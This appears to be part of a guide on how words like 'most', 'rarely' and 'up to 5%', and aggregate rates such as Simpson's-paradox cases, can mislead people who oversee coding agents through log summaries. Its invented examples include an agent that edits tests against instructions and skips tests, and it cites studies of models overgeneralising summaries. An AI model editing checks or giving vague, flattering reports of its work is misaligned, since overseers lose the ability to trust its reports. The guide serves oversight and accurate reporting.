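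Two sentences sometimes describe the data better than one. In Díaz-Hermida and Vidal's example of April temperatures, "many were warm" and "a few were low" both score 0.72, and together they describe the month better than either alone. A similar pair for the invented log would be "the agent tested its work in many runs and skipped the tests in several". If no word scores well, or several score about the same, Díaz-Hermida and Vidal suggest reporting that none of the words is adequate. That might be the most honest result at 62%, where "most" scores 0.64 and "about half" scores 0.53, and the writer should print the number.

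A summary can also give a range. Díaz-Hermida and Vidal describe an algorithm that finds the best-fitting range of a given maximum width and produces phrases such as "between 62.5% and 75%". But when each run is recorded as a yes or no, every range that contains the true share is equally correct. "Between 45% and 65%" and "between 60% and 80%" are both true of the invented log, although they give quite different impressions of the agent.

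### Fixed vocabularies

An organisation can take the choice away from individual writers by tying each word to a range. An invented house style might look like this:

| Share of runs | Word |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| Above 0% and below 10% | Rarely |
| 10% to below 40% | Sometimes |
| 40% to below 60% | About half the time |
| 60% to below 90% | Usually |
| 90% to below 100% | Almost always |
| 100% | Always |

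The table gives "usually" for the invented log. Every writer, human or machine, would use the same word for the same count, and a program could check each word against the table. Readers could also compare summaries from different months, which they can't do if one writer says "usually" where another says "often".

Replacing a count with a word can exaggerate small changes and hide large ones. If the agent tested its work in 1,180 of the next 2,000 runs, or 59%, the summary would change from "usually" to "about half the time". But a fall almost ten times as large, from 1,780 runs to 1,200, would leave "usually" in place, because 89% and 60% are in the same range.

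Sampling makes the boundaries even less reliable. An analyst who read only 100 of the 2,000 runs, chosen at random, would have about a 30% chance of finding fewer than 60 tested runs. The summary would then say "about half the time" only because of which runs were sampled.

A fixed vocabulary also gives minor and serious behaviour the same word when they occur at the same rate. At 3%, an agent "rarely" leaves a typing error in a comment and "rarely" deletes a customer's data, but an overseer might accept the first and shut down the agent over the second. Separate tables for minor and serious behaviour would help, although readers would then have to know which table applied.

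Words defined in a table can differ in meaning from ordinary English. Kowalczyk (2013), in *On Quantified Linguistic Approximation*, uses a list of seven quantifiers, from "none" to "all", and has a program choose the best match. In his examples a share of 0.83 becomes "most", but 0.57, 0.65 and 0.66 all become "few", and 0.15 becomes "some". On that scale the invented log would be summarised as "few of the runs were tested". This would mislead anyone who had not seen the definitions, even though the program applied them consistently.

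Printing the count beside the word, as in "usually (1,240 of 2,000 runs)", solves several of these problems with almost no drawback. The word still influences the reader's impression, but the reader can see the fall from 89% to 60% and can object to the choice of "few".

### How language models choose quantifiers

Most automated summaries don't use any of these formulas. A language model processes the run summaries or the counts and generates a likely word, with no stated definition of "most" that anyone could inspect.

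Montero and colleagues tested whether models choose quantifiers as people do. They recruited 240 people, 40 each for English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan. Each person saw images of 100 objects, some black squares and the rest white circles. They chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most", or the nearest equivalents in their language, to describe how many were squares. They then estimated the proportion of squares by choosing a band such as 21–30%. Five models that can read images did the same task about as many times.

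If a model is shown 80 squares and answers "some", the estimate shows whether it miscounted them or counted well but uses "some" unusually. The models o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, estimated proportions better than GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. However, their better estimates did not lead them to choose words like "some" the way people do.

In most of the languages, people's choices formed a scale that ran from "a few" through "some" and "many" to "most". The exception was Catalan, where the words for "a few" and "some" covered the same range. The model o4-mini roughly followed the same scale. GLM-4.6V hardly used "many" and tended to use "some" instead. The three general-purpose models mostly didn't keep the words in order, although Molmo 2 did in English.

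The largest gap between people and models was in the typical use of "most". In all six languages, people used it most often for proportions of 91–100%. The two reasoning models used it most often somewhere between 51% and 70%, and the general-purpose models at 51–60%. GPT-4o used "most" for nearly every proportion. The middle half of its uses ran from 40% to 70%, which includes proportions below half, where "most" is false even in its logical sense of "more than half".

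So 62% is close to the typical "most" for these models and well below it for people. A model that writes "the agent tested its work in most runs" about the invented log would be correct by the logical definition, but the same sentence would also describe a log in which the agent tested its work in 95% of runs.

The experiment differs considerably from summarising logs, where a model that receives "1,240 of 2,000" as text doesn't have to estimate a proportion from a picture. Participants also had only four words to choose from. Without "almost all", their strongest word for an image with 95 squares was "most", which probably raised the human figure. In English, a statistical test of how word choice changed with the proportion found a significant difference between people and the reasoning models for three of the words, but not for "most". GPT-4o and o4-mini are also well behind current models.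 The study is still good evidence that models can have their own scale for these words, but it is only weak evidence of what scale a 2026 model uses.

### Summaries that claim more than their source

A model can also broaden a claim when it summarises a text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries written by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

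They counted a conclusion as generalised if it had any of three features. The right-hand column applies each of them to the invented log.

| Change | Example from the study | Equivalent in a log summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific or quantified group to a whole category | A result for patients after hip or knee surgery became a general statement that one drug "is more effective" | "In 1,240 of 2,000 runs, the agent ran the tests" becomes "the agent runs the tests" |
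| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not" cause more early heartbeats became "does not" | "Skipped the tests in 760 runs" becomes "skips the tests" |
| From description to advice | Results in support of a Mediterranean diet became a statement that doctors should consider it | "The agent tested its work in most runs" becomes "developers can accept its reports" |

The main measure is how many more summaries than abstracts contain a generalised conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. When ChatGPT-4o summarised all 100 after a simple request, 65 of its summaries did, an excess of 45. The table gives this excess, in percentage points, for four models and three prompts. The second prompt told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

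| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The study's headline range of 26–73% comes from the first three rows, so it describes three of the ten models. Claude models ranged from −1 to 20 and did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

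Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple request. Most models that received the accuracy prompt generalised more, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that an instruction to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. An overseer shouldn't rely on "be accurate" in a prompt as a safeguard without checking how it affects the output.

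Lowering the temperature setting, which makes the output less random, helped more. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. For the full articles, the odds were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those by medical experts, who wrote for other experts. Authors who wanted to publicise the findings might have been less careful.

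A generalised conclusion may still be true. The researchers checked only whether the source had made each wider claim, not whether the evidence supported it. Some of their cases are mild, since a change of tense was enough to count as a generalisation. Fidelity to the source is still the right standard for an audit, because an overseer reads the summary to learn what the log contains.

The percentages should not be applied to agent logs, because the sources were polished scientific prose and the models date from 2023 to early 2025. The newer models in the study mostly generalised more than the older ones, which is a reason to test current models rather than assume they generalise less. The test would be simple to repeat on logs by giving a model counts such as 1,240 of 2,000, asking for a summary, and recording how often the summary omits the number, the past tense or the fact that the result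 covers only these runs.

A program can partly remedy this, whatever the model's habits, by calculating the share, choosing the word from a fixed vocabulary, and requiring both to appear in the finished sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could also make models summarise results in the past tense, which suits logs because every logged run is already over.

### Sentences with no quantifier at all

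The most frequent change Peters and Chin-Yee found was from a quantified statement to a generic one. A generic statement describes a whole category without indicating how many of its members it covers. For example, "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. The equivalent for a coding agent is "the agent checks its work".

The sentence "the agent checks its work" has no quantifier Q, so neither the logical test nor the truth formula applies. A colleague could verify "most" by counting the runs and comparing the share with a cut-off, but this sentence has no cut-off. A writer could defend it at 62%, at 99%, or perhaps at 40% if other agents never test anything.

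Generics come easily to writers. Emerson cites evidence that they are a default way of thinking, and argues that they take less computation than exact quantifiers. "The agent checks its work" is also shorter than any version with a count. Generics are appropriate when they describe how a system works. If the software around an agent automatically runs the tests before every report, a summary can say "the system runs the tests before each report", and a percentage would add nothing.

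Problems arise when a writer turns a record of past runs into a general description of the agent. In the 400 runs discussed earlier, the agent edited a test against its instructions 12 times. "The agent does not edit tests" fits 97% of those runs, and ordinary English allows exceptions to general statements. For example, people accept "children like sweets" even though some children don't. But the statement leaves out the 12 edits the overseer was checking for. "The agent edited a test in 12 of 400 runs" is only a few words longer and gives the overseer something to act on.

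## What readers infer from quantifiers and numerical limits

Readers infer more from a summary than it literally says, and they act on those inferences. A manager who reads that a coding agent "skipped the tests in some runs" will probably assume that it ran them in most. But the sentence would also be true if the agent had skipped them in every run, because "some" literally means "at least one".

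The evidence on how readers interpret quantifiers and numerical limits comes from studies of students, patients and members of the public in linguistics, medicine and climate reporting. Applying it to people who oversee AI systems is an inference. Overseers may be better with numbers than the average patient, but they learned words like "rarely" from the same everyday English.

### Why "some" suggests "not most"

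The quantifiers "some", "many", "most" and "all" form a scale from weak to strong. Readers assume that a writer who could truthfully have used a stronger word would have used it, so they take a weaker word to mean that the stronger ones are false. Linguists call this scalar inference. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* gives the example "Some of the boys went to the theatre", which suggests that not many, not most and not all of them went.

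A writer can cancel the inference from "some" to "not all", because "not all" isn't part of what "some" means. "Some runs failed, and in fact all of them did" is a little odd but makes sense, whereas "Some runs failed, and in fact none did" is a contradiction. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) describes this difference and adds that the inference depends on the question under discussion. If a manager has asked whether any runs failed, "some runs failed" means yes. If the manager has asked whether they all failed, the same reply suggests that some succeeded. People who read an aggregate summary often don't know which question the analyst was answering.

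The strength of the inference also differs between words. According to *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), people reliably infer "not all" from "some" but rarely infer "not hot" from "warm".

Readers can safely infer "not most" from "some" only if the writer knew about all the cases. Suppose an analyst opened three of 2,000 transcripts and found that the agent had skipped the tests in all three. It would be accurate and suitably cautious to write that the agent skipped the tests in "some runs". A reader who took this to mean "not most" would be mistaking the analyst's caution for information about the other 1,997 runs.

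### The speaker–listener model

Li, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, express this reasoning as a formula. They use the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener works out what a speaker probably meant by considering when the speaker would have chosen that word:

belief in a share, given the word ∝ chance that a speaker would use the word for that share × prior belief in the share

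The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two numbers for each possible share, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

As an invented example, suppose the agent skipped the tests in 5%, 30%, 60% or 90% of runs, and the writer of the summary chose the words "some runs". A writer might prefer "a few" at 5% and "most" at 60% or 90%, so the chances of choosing "some" might be 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A reader with no prior view starts by giving each share a probability of 0.25, then multiplies it by the chance that the writer would choose "some" for that share. The result for the 30% share is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the four results add up to 0.375. The reader therefore gives the 30% share a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.375, or about 0.53.

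The table also includes a reader who trusts the agent, with priors of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and one who distrusts it, with the same priors in reverse order.

| Share of runs without tests | Chance that the writer uses "some" | Belief with no prior view | Belief of a trusting reader | Belief of a distrustful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 27% | 43% | 17% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 53% | 51% | 35% |
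| 60% | 0.2 | 13% | 4% | 26% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 7% | 2% | 22% |

If readers took "some" to mean only "at least one", a reader with no prior view would estimate a 50% chance that the agent had skipped the tests in more than half of its runs. In this model, that estimate falls to 20%, compared with 6% for the trusting reader and 48% for the distrustful one. Two colleagues can therefore read the same accurate sentence, reason correctly, and reach very different conclusions about the agent.

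The model also shows how a machine-written summary could mislead readers who don't know how the machine uses words. Montero and colleagues found that GLM-4.6V tended to say "some" where people say "many". Suppose a summarising model's chances of using "some" were 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A reader with no prior view who knew this would infer a 40% chance that the agent had skipped the tests in more than half of its runs. A reader who assumed that the model used words as people do would still infer 20%.

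Readers can adjust to how a writer uses quantifiers. *If so many are "few," how few are "many"?* reports two experiments in which training changed what people understood by "many" or "few", and training on one word also changed how they understood the other. An overseer who receives weekly summaries that include the counts might learn how a model uses these words in a similar way, but an outside auditor who reads a single summary could not.

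### What people mean by each word

Li and colleagues also collected a dataset, QuRe, to see which quantifiers people use for which percentages. They took Wikipedia sentences that contained percentages and asked crowd workers to replace one percentage in each with a quantifier from a list of 15. In a sentence about a neighbourhood's population, for example, "4% Hispanic" became "few Hispanic". Three people rewrote each of the 744 sentences, and the researchers kept the most popular word.

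| Word | Average share it replaced | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 9 |
| Usually | 69% | 25 |
| Most | 69% | 19 |
| Some | 23% | 19 |
| Seldom | 11% | 12 |
| Few | 7% | 9 |

The averages are in a sensible order, but the spread is wide, and the workers often disagreed about which word to use (Fleiss' kappa was 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The average for "all" is well below 100%, so an overseer who reads "all runs" shouldn't assume there were no exceptions.

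Li and colleagues asked 25 crowd workers what percentage or range each quantifier suggested. The workers placed "some" closer to "few" than to "most", and "few" and "most" hardly overlapped. But the researchers' charts include a percentage in a word's range if more than 10% of respondents chose it, so three of the 25 workers were enough. The sample is large enough to support the order of the words but not their exact boundaries.

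The researchers then tested whether the speaker–listener formula could recover the original percentages from the rewritten sentences. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to estimate how well each word fitted each percentage. The formula's predicted ranges overlapped the correct ones more than those from a literal reading, scoring 26.3 out of 100 compared with 21.7. Its single best guess was right only 25% of the time, compared with 24% for the literal reading. Current models would probably do better, but half of the sentences contained no other clue to the percentage, so no reader could recover the exact number from them.

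In another test, 40 crowd workers chose between the two methods' ranges. For "some kites are made of plastic", 62% preferred the formula's 10–50% to the literal reading's 80–100%. But for "most owls live in forests", 66% preferred the literal reading's 80–100% to the formula's 60–100%. This fits Montero and colleagues' finding that people most often use "most" for shares above 90%.

### "Few" and "a few"

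In the earlier example, an agent edited a test against its instructions in 12 of 400 runs. A summary could report that it did so "in a few runs" or "in few runs". Both phrases fit the count, but "a few" tends to draw readers' attention to the 12 runs in which the agent edited the test, and "few" to the 388 in which it did not.

The psychologists Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford studied this effect. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* repeats their example of a plane crash. A speaker can naturally say "a few passengers were killed in the crash, which is a terrible thing" or "few passengers were killed in the crash, which is a good thing", and the number of deaths could be the same in both cases. After "a few", "which" refers to the deaths, and after "few" it refers to the passengers who did not die.

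In a statement about how many passengers died, Moxey and Sanford call those who died the reference set and the rest the complement set. *Anaphoric Reference to Quantified Expressions in Swedish* summarises their English-language experiments. After a positive quantifier, such as "some" or "a few", people almost always take a following word like "they" to mean the reference set. After a negative one, such as "few" or "not many", people can take it to mean either set. People also tend to give reasons why something happened after a positive quantifier, and reasons why it did not after a negative one.

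A manager who reads that the agent edited a test "in a few runs" will probably think about the 12 edits and wonder what caused them, while one who reads "in few runs" is more likely to think about the other 388 runs and why the agent usually obeys. Both summaries are accurate, but only the first is likely to prompt an investigation.

### Phrases that work as advice

Words for probability have a direction too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a test for it in which people complete a sentence. They complete "It is possible that she will win, because …" with her strengths, and "It is uncertain that she will win, because …" with her opponent's strengths.

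Whether a phrase points towards an outcome or away from it can matter more than the probability it conveys. In an experiment that Teigen (2025) recalls in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when he told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

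Teigen and Wibecke Brun found a similar effect on decisions. They described a patient considering a new treatment for migraine. When participants read that there was "some possibility" it would help, nearly all advised her to try it. When they read that this was "quite uncertain", only a third did, although people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Of those given a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

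An investigator who isn't sure whether an agent copied customer records could write "there is some possibility that it did" or "it is quite uncertain whether it did". If overseers respond as Teigen and Brun's participants did, the first wording would make them much more likely to investigate. Teigen also reports research by Marie Juanchich and others which found that people tend to disregard low-probability events described as "unlikely". The researchers recommend "a low probability" instead, because it draws attention to the event. This seems sensible for a rare but serious fault.

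Readers may also infer what the writer expected. In another experiment Teigen describes, people tended to call a probability "probable" if it had risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" if it had fallen from 90% to 60%. A language model might write "not many runs" only because the phrase is common, but a reader could still conclude that someone had expected more runs.

### How patients read "common" and "rare"

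In 1998, the European Commission recommended five terms for the frequency of side effects in drug leaflets. "Common", for instance, means that a side effect occurs in at least 1% but fewer than 10% of patients. Researchers have tested these terms more thoroughly than most such terms, so they are a useful example for anyone who wants to give fixed meanings to words in a log summary.

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials from two British research groups. Participants read a short leaflet that gave the frequency of a side effect in either words or numbers, then estimated how likely it was. Those who read the words gave much higher estimates.

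Under current guidelines, manufacturers should print a numerical limit beside each term. Webster, Weinman and Rubin showed this combined form to 1,003 adults in England and asked how likely they would be to get the side effect themselves (*How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?*, 2017). The table gives the main results of both studies.

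| Term | Official meaning | Extra estimate from words compared with numbers (percentage points) | People who thought the effect likely or very likely for them, with the limit printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 | 52% |
| Common | 1% to below 10% | 35 | 45% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to below 1% | 11 | 8% |
| Rare | 0.01% to below 0.1% | 10 | 6% |
| Very rare | Below 0.01% | No pooled figure | 4% |

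The answers for "very common" could be right, because the term also covers a side effect that occurs in 80% of patients. But a "common" side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in ten, and 45% of people expected to get it. Half the people were asked about dizziness and the other half about kidney failure, which made little difference except for the term "rare".

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* summarises a trial of 120 patients taking statins that shows the size of the error most clearly. Patients who read "common" gave an average estimate of 34.2%, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%, and the first is at least 180 times the frequency that "rare" officially means.

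The official scale gives frequency words much lower values than ordinary English does, so these results don't show that people overestimate every frequency word. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "rarely" to mean 7.5% on average. People make the corresponding mistake when they have to choose the official term for a given frequency. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants described 1 in 200 as "common", and only 29% chose the official term, "uncommon".

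The agent that edited a test in 3% of its runs did so about 12 times in 400, but a reader told that it "rarely" did so might therefore expect about 30. The invented house style described earlier, which used "rarely" for anything below 10%, is closer to ordinary usage than the Commission's scale is.

Participants in the drug trials were also less willing to take the medicine when they had read words instead of numbers. In oversight, a manager who overestimates how likely a fault is might restrict an agent unnecessarily, which is usually a smaller mistake than ignoring a serious fault. The climate research is more worrying because it shows that people can also underestimate probabilities.

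### How readers interpret climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a similar scale in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and give a number for each probability term. The answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when participants had the definitions in front of them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises this and related work as showing that access to the table of definitions helped only slightly,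 that the meanings people gave different terms overlapped, and that some people put the terms in the wrong order.

Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Averaging may explain part of this, because if a term means more than 90%, bad misreadings can only be too low, and they pull the average down.

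For a summary of agent behaviour, this would mean that readers underestimate frequent problems and overestimate rare ones. Budescu warned of the same danger for climate reports, telling SciDev.Net reporters Verma, Howgego and Padma that cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message.

The international study also tested a remedy. According to Budescu's summary for an IPCC (2016) meeting, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read the sentences either as published, with the table of definitions, or with the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, reported that putting the range in the sentence doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms. It also made interpretations more similar across countries, according to Fordham University, where Budescu worked.

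Both groups had the definitions, so the difference came from where the definitions appeared. If an organisation defines "usually" in an appendix to its summaries, the definition is unlikely to have much effect on how readers interpret the word.

Another weakness of a defined term is that its meaning depends partly on the terms the writer did not choose. In Teigen's example, an intelligence report calls a terrorist attack "unlikely". Most readers would find this reassuring, but a reader who knows the scale would notice that the analyst did not write "highly unlikely" and would worry more.

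### Upper and lower limits

Summaries often give a limit instead of an exact figure, such as "up to 5% of runs", "fewer than 1%" or "more than 90%". These look more precise than words but can cover a wide range of counts. For 2,000 runs, "fewer than 1%" covers anything from 0 to 19, which is a large difference if the behaviour is deleting a customer's data. "More than 90%" allows up to 199 exceptions.

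Readers assume that the writer chose an informative limit, so they expect the actual figure to be near it. In Teigen's example, a forecast of "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming could literally mean any higher figure, but people would expect something close, such as 1.7, because a forecaster who expected much more would have named a higher limit. Similarly, a reader of "up to 5% of runs" will probably imagine a figure close to 5%, although the phrase also fits 0.5%.

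A limit can also make a quantity seem large or small. A lecture with "more than 100" students sounds crowded, whereas one with "less than 150" suggests empty seats, though 120 students would fit both descriptions. Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Teigen asked people to explain why a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size, and people mostly gave reasons why it would melt. When the chance was "under 50%", they mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down. A chance of 40% fits both phrases, but the phrase with the lower number made people think more about melting.

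If an agent ran the tests in 62% of runs, "more than 60%" presents the result as an achievement and "fewer than 65%" presents it as a shortfall. The upper limit, "fewer than 65%", probably has the stronger effect. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) reports three studies in which people used lower limits more often than upper limits and considered them more appropriate in most contexts. Writers can use "more than" as a neutral default, but readers perceive "less than" as a kind of negation that reveals what the writer is concerned about.

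Readers can mistake a switch between lower and upper limits for a trend. People who hear that tomorrow's temperature will be "above" some value expect it to be warmer than today, and people who hear "below" expect it to be colder. Experts who change from a "more than" estimate to a "less than" estimate also seem less consistent than those who keep to one form. If a summary reports "more than 60%" in March and "less than 65%" in April, a manager may conclude that the agent is getting worse, although the rate could have been 62% in both months.

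### "Can", "likely" and "certain"

When a summary gives an amount, such as the cost or length of a run, readers infer different things from "will" and "can". In a study that Teigen describes in both works, people looked at test results for computer batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They tended to say that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5 hours, even when only 5–10% of the batteries had lasted 3.5 hours. A summary that says "a run can cost $40" may therefore describe the most expensive of thousands of runs, in which case a reader who budgets $40 for every run will set aside far too much.

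People tend to use "likely" for values in the middle of a range. Teigen and his colleagues showed participants a chart of the possible costs of a highway project. The middle band, 100 to 110 million dollars, had a probability of only 16%, but 79% of participants called a cost in that band "likely". Few used the word for costs at either end of the chart, although each end also had a probability of 16%. None of these three ranges would count as "likely" on a scale that defines the word as a probability of at least 66%.

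Adding "certain" can make a statement less convincing. People found "Jack has two cars" more believable than the same statement described as certain. The assurance suggests that someone had doubted the claim and that "two" might mean "at least two". "The agent edited two tests" is therefore better in an audit than "it is certain that the agent edited two tests", which may make readers wonder whether it edited more.

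### Numbers, words or both

Writers could avoid many of these problems by giving only the number. In the ten drug trials, participants' average estimates were 3–54 percentage points too high when they read words and 2–20 points too high when they read numbers. Participants were also more satisfied with numbers. *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions* examined eight studies comparing the two, and in five of them people who read words had greater expectations of side effects.

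Numbers also reduce differences in how readers interpret a statement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews suggesting that each person interprets a word like "likely" consistently, but that interpretations vary widely between people. One person may take it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Other studies dispute that individuals are so consistent, because context can change how they interpret the word.

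Still, many people misread numbers. In the drug trials that reported this result, only 9–50% of participants who were given the frequency as a number stated it correctly. The others may have had difficulty with percentages or thought their own risk was higher than average. An overseer could similarly adjust a reported rate upward, believing, perhaps correctly, that the company's own uses of the agent are riskier than the logged ones.

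Numbers suggest a conclusion less strongly than words do, so they leave more of the decision to the reader. In the migraine study, for example, participants who received a number split 58 to 42. This is useful when the overseer is supposed to decide, but less so when the writer has good reason to raise an alarm, because a busy manager can't tell from "3%" alone whether that is acceptable.

Many organisations also prefer words because a number can give a false impression of precision, as *Verbal probabilities* explains. This objection is reasonable for a forecast based on judgement, but much weaker for a count from a log, where "12 of 400 runs" is what the analyst found. It is somewhat stronger if a judge model produced the labels and nobody has checked them, but then the writer should report that problem, because replacing "12" with "a few" would hide it.

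An experiment asked 134 people to estimate the risk of side effects from tamoxifen, a cancer drug. Their estimates were more accurate with exact frequencies than with ranges for two of the four side effects and for the overall risk. This result favours writing "12 of 400 runs" in a log rather than "up to 5% of runs".

The effect of combining words and numbers may depend on which is added to which. The IPCC studies found a clear benefit from adding numbers to words. Readers given both can still overestimate a risk, as 45% of Webster and colleagues' participants did when they expected to get a side effect that the survey described as "common" and affecting up to 1 in 10. In medicine, the question is often what happens when a writer adds words to numbers. One trial in Büchter and colleagues' review suggests that the word partly cancels the benefit of the number, although this comes from an analysis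 the reviewers had not planned in advance. Of two later studies on expectations of side effects, one had mixed results and the other found no effect.

The safest conclusion is that a summary using a word such as "rarely" should always include the number, while a summary with a clear number may not need the word. Teigen reports a recommendation to put the number first when using both, because people keep their usual reading of a word even when a number follows to explain it. For example, "in 12 of 400 runs, which is rare for this task" would be better than "rarely (12 of 400 runs)".

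Teigen also advises writers to phrase a message in more than one way, such as "likely, but far from certain", so that readers see both sides. This is easy with counts: "The agent ran the tests in 1,240 of 2,000 runs and skipped them in 760" draws attention to both groups of runs and is only five words longer than a version that mentions only one group.

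## How a true aggregate statement can mislead

"The agent ran the tests in 1,240 of 2,000 runs and skipped them in 760" is exact, but a manager could still draw the wrong conclusion from it because it doesn't identify the runs in which the agent skipped the tests.

### One rate for two kinds of work

Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 invented runs were routine edits, such as rewording a web page, and 400 were database migrations, which reorganise a company's stored records. Developers can usually undo a bad edit in minutes, but a bad migration can destroy data.

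| Type of task | Runs | Runs in which the agent ran the tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 1,600 | 1,200 | 75% |
| Database migrations | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,240 | 62% |

"The agent tested its work in most runs" is true overall but false for the migrations, where a failure does the most damage. The agent tested its work in 10% of migrations, which made up 20% of runs, and in 75% of the other runs, so the overall rate was 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 10% = 62%. A manager who relied on that rate and let the agent carry out migrations unattended would expect it to test about six in ten of them, when it tests one in ten.

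Migrations make up a fifth of all runs but nearly half of the untested ones (360 of 760). If untested migrations were as likely to go wrong as untested edits but cost a hundred times as much to repair, they would account for 99% of the expected repair cost from skipping tests.

A change in the mix of work can also create a false trend. If the agent had 1,900 edits and 100 migrations the next month and tested the same share of each as before, its overall testing rate would rise from 62% to 72%. The rate would still rise to 67% if the agent tested less of both, covering only 70% of edits and 5% of migrations.

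*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests that five coding agents, including Devin and OpenAI's Codex, submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. Developers accepted 61.6% of Devin's pull requests overall, but only 45.6% of its bug fixes. The statement "Developers accepted most of Devin's pull requests" was therefore true overall but false for bug fixes. Devin's overall acceptance rate was also well below Codex's 77.9%, but its rate for tests was slightly higher (64.7% compared with 59.6%), although that difference could be due to chance.

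These agents have changed a lot since then, and acceptance doesn't prove that code is good. But acceptance rates varied widely by type of task, from 55.4% for performance improvements to 84.0% for routine maintenance. Pinna and colleagues recommend that researchers report each agent's mix of tasks alongside its overall rate.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose the company also has an agent B, which it uses mostly for migrations, and compares it with the existing agent, A.

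| Type of task | Agent A ran the tests in | Agent B ran the tests in |
|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 1,200 of 1,600 runs (75%) | 320 of 400 runs (80%) |
| Database migrations | 40 of 400 runs (10%) | 320 of 1,600 runs (20%) |
| All | 1,240 of 2,000 runs (62%) | 640 of 2,000 runs (32%) |

Agent B tests its work more often than agent A in both types of task, but its overall rate is about half of A's because most of its runs are migrations, which both agents rarely test. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The summary "agent A tests its work almost twice as often as agent B" would be accurate, but a manager who replaced B with A because of it would get work that is tested less often on both types of task.

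An analyst can make the comparison fair by applying both agents' rates to the same mix of tasks. With four edits for every migration, A would test 62% of runs and B would test 68%. With four migrations for every edit, A would test 23% and B would test 32%. B has the higher overall rate with both mixes, but the manager can't see from the overall rates how rarely both agents test migrations, so the breakdown by task is still worth including.

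Reversals like this occur in real data. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) gives a medical example with two groups of patients. One treatment succeeded more often than the other in each group (93% versus 87%, and 73% versus 69%), but less often across all patients (78% versus 83%).

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found a partial reversal among coding agents. In a set of 33,596 pull requests, they treated those that listed a co-author as joint work between an agent and a person. This label is imperfect because Claude Code and Codex often list themselves as co-authors. Developers merged 53.8% of the joint pull requests and 79.8% of the others, which suggests that human involvement made the work worse.

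For four of the five agents, however, pull requests with a co-author did better. GitHub Copilot's success rates were 47.4% with a co-author and 6.2% without, and Devin's were 55.1% and 21.6%. The gaps for the other three agents were small enough to be due to chance. The overall result came mainly from Codex, which submitted 64.9% of the pull requests, had a high success rate and hardly ever listed a co-author.

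The conclusion that human co-authors help may also be wrong. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same codebase, Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 percentage points to 1.6. Copilot's gap remained large until they excluded pull requests with only one commit, many of which were unfinished drafts. It then fell to 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Only 38 of Copilot's remaining pull requests had no co-author, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

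Excluding single-commit pull requests from the last comparison may also hide part of a real benefit, because a person who improves an agent's draft will often add a commit.

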